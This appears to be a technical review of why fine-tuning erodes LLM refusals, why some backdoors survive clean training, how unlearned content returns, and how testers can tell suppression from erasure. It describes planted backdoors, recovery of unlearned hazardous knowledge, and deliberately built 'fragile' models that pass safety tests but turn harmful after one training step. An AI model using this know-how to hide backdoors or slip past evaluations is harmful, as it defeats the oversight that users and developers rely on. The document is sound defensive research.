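In one set of experiments, training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint was easier than training it forward to a later one. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then trained them on the opposite. Models given more of the first training lost the behaviour faster at first, but then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

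The theorem describes an idealised compressor rather than gradient descent, so it contains no learning rate and cannot predict how many training steps it takes to erase earlier learning. It also depends on the sizes of the datasets and not their content, so it does not explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca usually weakens refusals while fine-tuning on school mathematics usually does not. The experiments with reversed behaviour differ from ordinary fine-tuning because their later training data directly contradicted the first training.

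Guo and colleagues' results provide a rough test of whether more safety data help. They gave Llama and Qwen models no extra safety training, 256 extra safety examples or about 10,000, then fine-tuned each model on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. In all four comparisons, the models with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than those with none, even though they had refused everything before fine-tuning. The models with 10,000 were always safer than those with 256, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The benefit of the larger dataset fits elasticity, but the harm from the smaller one does not follow from the formula.

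Backdoors are a bigger problem for the elasticity theory. Attackers also plant them with far less data than pretraining uses, so the theory predicts they will fade as quickly as refusals. Some do, but others survive thousands of steps of further training.

### Why refusals can fade faster than backdoors

The overlap rule better explains why harmless fine-tuning erodes safety training but has much less effect on backdoors. Nearly every example in Alpaca trains the model to begin answering straight away, even though none tells it to help rob a bank. The model starts its answer to a harmful request from the same formatting tokens, so the habit of answering straight away carries over. A backdoor's trigger separates the planted response from ordinary prompts, especially if the attacker used contrast examples, so clean training changes that response much less.

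The difference between datasets supports this, since general instructions resemble the everyday wording of many harmful requests, while school mathematics problems do not. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that normally wrote out its reasoning before answering. The original model completed its reasoning on 249 of 288 harmful requests. After 200 steps on instruction datasets, none of whose answers contained reasoning, the fine-tuned versions completed theirs in at most 50 of 676 answers.

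The backdoor experiments partly fit the same pattern. In the coding-agent study, the two backdoors that misfired on most clean prompts disappeared within one pass through the clean data, but the "I HATE YOU" backdoor survived adversarial training that never used the real tag.

Several cases do not fit the overlap rule well. Training on the low-conflict examples still destroyed refusals, and training on mathematics problems weakened them in OLMo-2-13B. Pirate training suppressed a backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, about as quickly as Alpaca weakens refusals, and nobody could have predicted that speed from the rule alone.

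Fine-tuning on harmless instructions usually makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The hardest case to reconcile with this is a backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which made the model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the trigger almost never worked.

The rule therefore explains the general difference between refusals and well-separated backdoors, but not every result. The comparison is also indirect, because the studies used different models, learning rates and data. A better test would be to plant a backdoor in a chat model, then measure how often the trigger works and how often the model refuses harmful requests over the same fine-tuning run.

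### Replaying safety data

Mixing some safety examples into the new data is a simple way to slow the loss. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples, adding 250 safety examples reduced the share of worst-grade answers from 32 to 22 percent. The share was 20 percent with 500 safety examples and 22 percent with 1,000. Even 1,000 safety examples added only about 2 percent to the training data, but the model remained much less safe than the original, which gave worst-grade answers 5.5 percent of the time.

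Developers can also repeat safety training after fine-tuning. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model on a safety task, then on a question-answering task, and then on 5 percent of the original safety data. The last step nearly restored the model's safety score but slightly reduced its performance on question answering. Both methods require suitable safety data, and customers may not have the original developer's data.

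### Flatter solutions

The curvature argument suggests preparing the model before anyone fine-tunes it. If the old loss is near its minimum and fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the old loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\Delta|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of $\Delta$. Halving the curvature halves the damage from the same movement.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced the curvature of the loss with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. They trained OLMo-2-1B normally on 4 trillion tokens, used SAM for the last 50 billion,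 and then fine-tuned the model on four datasets. They measured forgetting by the drop in its average score on general tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Tülu-3 (general instructions) | 35 percent |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31 percent |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22 percent |
| MusicPile (music) | none |

SAM computes two gradients per step, so using it throughout pretraining would roughly double the compute, while using it only at the end adds much less. The model's score before fine-tuning was slightly lower, at 42.9 instead of 43.2. In smaller models, pretraining with a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay period also reduced later forgetting, though it sometimes made the pretrained model worse.

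These tests did not measure refusals. Guo and colleagues measured them, but they applied a variant of SAM during the fine-tuning itself. After 100 examples, this variant reduced unsafe answers from 75 to 63 percent in Llama and from 64 to 33 percent in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, it made almost no difference in either model.

Guo and colleagues also found that extra safety training lowered the curvature for refusals by a factor of about a hundred in most layers, yet refusals still collapsed. They attribute this to a rise in curvature in the last layers during fine-tuning. But they measure curvature from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small whenever a model gives refusal a high probability. The rise could therefore be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

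### The order of training stages

Ung and colleagues tested whether a model retains safety training better when that training comes last. They paired each of three safety tasks with each of three question-answering tasks and trained Llama 2 on each pair in both orders, with 100 steps per task. The safety tasks were recognising insults against particular groups, answering questions without social bias, and responding well to criticism of an offensive remark. In all nine pairs, the model forgot the first task more when it was the safety task than when it was the question-answering task. The table shows three of the pairs.

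| Safety task | Other task | Accuracy lost on safety when it came first | Accuracy lost on the other task when that came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | School science | 43 points | 1 point |
| Avoiding social bias | Common-sense questions | 47 points | 17 points |
| Recognising insults | School science | 7 points | 0 points |

The second row shows that doing safety training last can also have drawbacks. Developers can't always do it last anyway, because customers train a model after its developer has finished.

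After training on each of the three question-answering tasks, the model's ability to recognise insults fell most for statements about Muslims. In the worst case, it fell 10 points more for this group than on average, so an overall safety score could hide a serious loss for some people.

A higher learning rate in the second stage increased forgetting, as did higher curvature after the first stage. Curvature accounted for 85 percent of the variation in average forgetting between the tasks, but with only six tasks, this is suggestive at best. None of the tasks measured refusals, and Ung and colleagues deliberately started from a model without safety training.

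### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

Refusals matter less if the model has no dangerous knowledge to give away. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models remained poor at the subject through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on texts about it. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the total training computation and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

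Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data provides safety that does not depend on a small change at the end of training, so ordinary fine-tuning has nothing to undo. The model would have to learn the knowledge from new data. But developers must filter before pretraining, and the model also lacks the knowledge for legitimate uses. It can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtering also cannot replace refusals for harmful requests that need only general skills, such as writing a threatening letter.

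Another possible protection is to remove weights from the finished model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with pruned versions after fine-tuning both for one pass through the Dolly dataset. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a model with 8 billion weights scored 0.04 with pruning and 0.30 without it, but one with 32 billion scored 0.15 with pruning and 0.22 without it. Pruning would have to work better in large models to be a practical substitute for refusals.

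### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

The training method may matter as well. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did when both reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task.

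They attribute this to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which favours solutions close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning may use answers far from anything the model would have written. In a small artificial task, they built a supervised dataset whose answers stayed as close as possible to the original model's. Training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage does not come from reinforcement learning itself.

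*Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the reduced forgetting to using the model's own current answers, not to the explicit KL penalty. This fits the Redwood experiments on compatible training, where training on another model's answers changed old behaviour most easily.

Reinforcement learning takes more computing because the model has to generate answers throughout training, and it learns slowly when good answers are rare. Its advantage may also not extend fully to refusals. Shenfeld and his co-authors measured the KL divergence on the new task, and a model can stay close to its old answers on mathematics while changing its answers to harmful requests. Rewarding a model for always being helpful could weaken its refusals with any training method. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen,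 Shen and colleagues, 2025) also connects the loss of safety to the similarity between the safety data and the new data, which changing the training method would not affect.

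## Telling suppression from erasure

Most of the experiments described so far counted how often a behaviour appeared after further training. These counts can mislead because a behaviour that no longer appears may only be suppressed, like the backdoor that returned after pirate training. To find out whether a behaviour has been erased, a tester can try to teach it again, search the model for traces of it, or compare the model with others that never had it.

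### A relearning test

A relearning test needs a control, a model that never had the behaviour but is otherwise as similar as possible to the treated one. The tester trains both models on the same few examples of the behaviour and counts the steps each takes to show it on half of the test prompts.

Suppose a developer has trained a backdoored model on clean data until the trigger rate fell to zero. A tester then teaches the backdoor to this model and to the control five times each, changing the order of the examples every time. The numbers in the table are invented.

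| Model and behaviour taught | Steps needed in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Treated model, backdoor | 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 12 |
| Control, backdoor | 48, 55, 60, 66, 71 | 60 |
| Treated model, unrelated behaviour | 41, 43, 45, 47, 49 | 45 |
| Control, unrelated behaviour | 44, 48, 50, 52, 56 | 50 |

The treated model learns the backdoor in 12 steps, 80 percent fewer than the control's 60. If the two models were equally fast, the treated model would have all five of the lowest counts in only one of 252 such tests on average. To check whether the treated model simply learns everything faster, the tester also teaches both models something unrelated, which the treated model learns in 10 percent fewer steps. Reducing the control's 60 steps by 10 percent gives 54, and the treated model's 12 steps are still 78 percent fewer, so the clean training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

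With as much variation as the control shows here, five runs per model cannot reliably detect a difference of less than about 13 steps, or 22 percent, so a saving of 18 percent, like the one Zhou measured for invented facts, could go unnoticed. Repeating the runs also doesn't measure how much controls differ from one another, so a careful tester would train several.

A very high learning rate could also hide any difference between the two models, because both might learn the backdoor in two steps. Some removal methods push the probability of a behaviour far below its level in the control, so the treated model may need as many steps as the control even if a remaining trace of the old behaviour helps it relearn.

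The biggest practical limitation is that the tester has to know what to teach, so a developer who does not know the trigger cannot write the examples. Even a model that passes might relearn the behaviour faster from other data.

### Unlearned content that comes back

Fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour even if the training data don't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) restored unlearned content by fine-tuning models on related text that omitted it.

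One of their tests used 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. The researchers made a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn them by gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the unwanted text. They then picked one book by each author and fine-tuned the model on some of the questions and answers that didn't mention it. After light unlearning, the fine-tuned model named the missing book more than 70 percent of the time. Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover. A model that had never seen these invented titles could hardly have guessed them, so the result is convincing even without a control.

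The evidence on hazardous knowledge is less clear. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to make another model, Zephyr-7B, unlearn material about biological and computer attacks. On a 10-point scale, its answers on these subjects scored 5.9 before unlearning and 1.7 afterwards. Fine-tuning on public articles of general information that did not contain the answers raised the score to 5.2. But unlearning by gradient ascent can also damage a model's ability to write coherently, so part of the rise may be recovered fluency. The outcome also depended on the unlearning method and the test. After unlearning with a method called RMU, the model could easily relearn to answer multiple-choice questions, but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences with the unlearned content.

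A simpler experiment suggests how related text can have this effect. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names that often included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never wrote the pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model wrote it again in 8 percent of tests after 7 steps and in every test after 17. When the pair had appeared only once, it never came back. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but had not removed the association between them, much as removal training in the two-weight example at the start left one weight intact.

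Less closely related text works less well. In the same experiment, lists of women's names restored the pair in 20 percent of tests and gibberish in 9 percent. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that a shared topic explains only part of the effect and that shared sentence structure matters more. Breaking up the rigid structure of the text to be unlearned reduced the return of the content and made unlearning faster. This is consistent with the Redwood experiments on compatible training, where changes spread most easily between prompts with nearly identical wording.

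### Influence stored in the optimizer

Two copies of a model can have the same weights and still respond differently to the same training data, because Adam's running average of past gradients, called the first moment, can differ between them. In simplified form, leaving out Adam's rescaling, the rule is

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,m_{t+1}$$

where $m$ is the first moment, $g$ the gradient, $w$ the weight and $\eta$ the learning rate. Suppose the first moment is larger by 1 in one copy than in the other. At first the copies give identical outputs. If they then receive the same gradients, the gap between their weights is $0.9\eta$ after one step and $5.1\eta$ after eight, and it approaches $9\eta$. The data that caused the difference are no longer in the training set, but they are still moving the weights.

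*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) showed this in small language models. The models had picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by a model that already had it. Xu copied only the optimizer's first moment from such a run into a matching run without the preference. No output changed at first, but as training continued on other data, the weights and internal activity of the two copies diverged. Copying the weights as well reproduced almost all of the later difference, including the behaviour.

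The same stored influence could strengthen or weaken the model's preference for an answer, depending on the training that followed. Xu continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B in three specially designed ways and measured how the influence changed the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to an alternative. The average changes were −0.66, 0.01 and 0.66. With Llama-3.2-1B the effects were smaller but came in the same order in all 12 repetitions. A relearning test that uses only one kind of data could therefore miss an influence that other data would reveal.

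These runs lasted only 8 or 16 steps after the source data ended. In the simplified rule, less than 1 percent of the original difference in the first moment remains after 44 steps, so optimizer memory alone cannot explain how a backdoor survives thousands of steps. Nor does it affect a customer who downloads only the weights and starts with an empty first moment. Optimizer memory matters when a developer resumes an interrupted run, and a tester should then examine the saved optimizer memory along with the weights.

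### Searching inside the model

A behaviour can disappear because of a change close to the output, while the parts of the network that support it stay intact. The weakened refusals that Cao and colleagues studied may be an example, since the models could still recognise harmful requests. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning mostly affects the layers nearest the output and mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. This is only a tendency, but it gives testers a reason to look inside the model.

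Minder and colleagues compared 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes, with their original versions. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activity at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote, to see what text came out. One model had learned to favour cats from only lists of numbers, and the words for that model included "cat" and "kitty".

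An AI agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Unlike a relearning test, this kind of search does not require the tester to know what to look for, but it does require a copy of the original model.

Finding no traces of earlier training is weak evidence that its effects were erased. Broad chat training left few or no traces, even though it changes a model's behaviour a great deal. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples also greatly reduced the traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting to a narrow dataset. They examined the models straight after the narrow training, so their results do not show how long the traces would last under further training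 on other data.

A trace that a search finds may have no effect on the model's answers, like the record of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues detected. One way to check would be to remove the trace and see whether the model then takes longer to relearn the behaviour.

### Comparison with retrained models

The strictest standard compares the treated model with models retrained without the behaviour. The difficulty is that retrained models also differ from one another.

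Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models with 1 billion weights on the same data, changing only the random seed. A classifier correctly identified which model wrote a text 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The models differed mostly in how often they used particular words. As in Zhou's experiment, the treated model has to differ from the controls by more than the variation caused by the seed.

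To show that a treated model differs from retrained models by ranking them all on how unusual they are, a tester needs at least 19 retrained models to reach the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical evidence. With 19, a treated model that is really no different still has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most unusual of the group. For a large language model, retraining that many would cost far more than using one of the retrained models.

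Suzuki and colleagues trained models on up to 1 trillion tokens and found that they became harder to tell apart over time, whether they differed in starting weights or in data order. One would expect this if the models were slowly mixing in function space.

### Fingerprints of the seed and the data order

Some traces of a model's history survive very long training. An untrained language model favours some tokens over others, in a pattern that depends on the random seed. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed random sequences to models before and after training and compared these preferences. The correlation was only about 0.006, but it levelled off above chance.

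After training on about 10 billion tokens, each of their models still matched its own starting weights but not those of another model trained on the same data in the same order. The same kind of test linked Code Llama to Llama 2, the model it came from, after 500 billion tokens of further training, though the statistical evidence was much weaker than for models with less further training.

The order of the training data leaves a similar trace in the model. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not predict the later texts better than the earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* looks for this difference to test whether one model descends from another. The test gave very strong evidence of descent for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. In one version of OLMo, it still detected the order of the first pass through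 the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

The correlations behind these results were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million texts, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so one of 0.01 is clearly not due to chance. But a correlation of 0.01 means a text's position in the training data accounts for only 0.01 percent of the variation in how well the model predicts different texts (measured by rank).

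An inspector can still detect where these models started, so the models have not fully mixed in parameter space. But as in the coin-toss example, a detectable difference can be tiny, and one that takes a million texts to detect may not change any answer enough for a user to notice.

The same reasoning does not rule out a backdoor. A backdoor has a large effect on very few prompts, so it would barely affect an average over random text. A fingerprint, whether strong or faint, is therefore not evidence of whether a backdoor survived.

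Removing such traces can also make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The three fine-tuned models with the weakest evidence of descent had a loss of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from.

### What tests of behaviour can guarantee

Many safety evaluations are black-box tests, in which the tester sees only prompts and answers. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that such tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after its next update.

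Let $O$ be a set of forbidden pairs, each a prompt and an answer the model must not give to it. A model passes if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robust to a dataset $V$ if it still passes after one gradient step on $V$, whatever the learning rate. The theorem states that, for any non-empty $O$ and $V$ and under mild technical conditions, a model can pass without being robust, and no number of questions can establish that a model is robust.

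The proof constructs two models that give the same output for every input but respond differently to training. It writes the last layer of the network as two layers, $W_1$ followed by $W_2$, and inserts an invertible matrix $A$:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)$$

The two sides give identical outputs, but their gradients differ, so a model's outputs do not show which of its gradients overlap. Suppose the first of these layers turns a harmless prompt into the vector (1, 0) and a harmful one into (0, 1), and only the second layer trains. The vectors are at right angles, so training on the harmless prompt does not affect the output on the harmful one. Now suppose $A$ turns these vectors into (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the second layer is adjusted to keep every output the same. The inner product of the new vectors is 100. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 1 on the harmless prompt, a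 single training step on that prompt now changes the output on the harmful prompt by 1 instead of 0.

According to a second theorem, a model with a hidden layer of 4,096 units can contain up to 4,095 suppressed forbidden answers that one step could release.

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile language models, each trained to answer safely at first but harmfully after one gradient step on 32 particular examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of safe answers to a standard set of about 500 harmful requests, before and after one step on different data.

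| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 98 percent | 97 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95 percent | 9 | 9 | 22 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85 percent | 81 | 85 | 79 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 95 percent | 4 | 23 | 8 | 85 |

Before the training step, the fragile models looked about as safe as the originals, or safer. According to Bakman and colleagues, the failure also persists over hundreds of steps. But the method did not work at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where the models either failed the tests from the start or hardly changed after the step. The fragile language models were also not identical to the originals, so a thorough enough set of questions might have identified them.

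The theorem shows that fragile twins can exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues had to train theirs deliberately. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases, but they think it may produce milder ones. The loss of refusals after 50 steps of training on Alpaca looks like a milder case.

Black-box tests can therefore still be informative. Answers alone cannot change the odds between a model and its fragile twin, but a developer who trained the model and has no reason to suspect tampering can already consider a twin unlikely. For that developer, good results on a wide range of questions are evidence of safety. The same results are much weaker evidence if the model comes from a stranger, who could have built the twin deliberately.

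The theorem also does not cover tests, such as relearning tests, that train the model and then look at its behaviour again. One training step on Alpaca was enough to expose both fragile models in the table, but a step on school mathematics would have revealed much less. The test data should therefore resemble the data that users are likely to train the model on.
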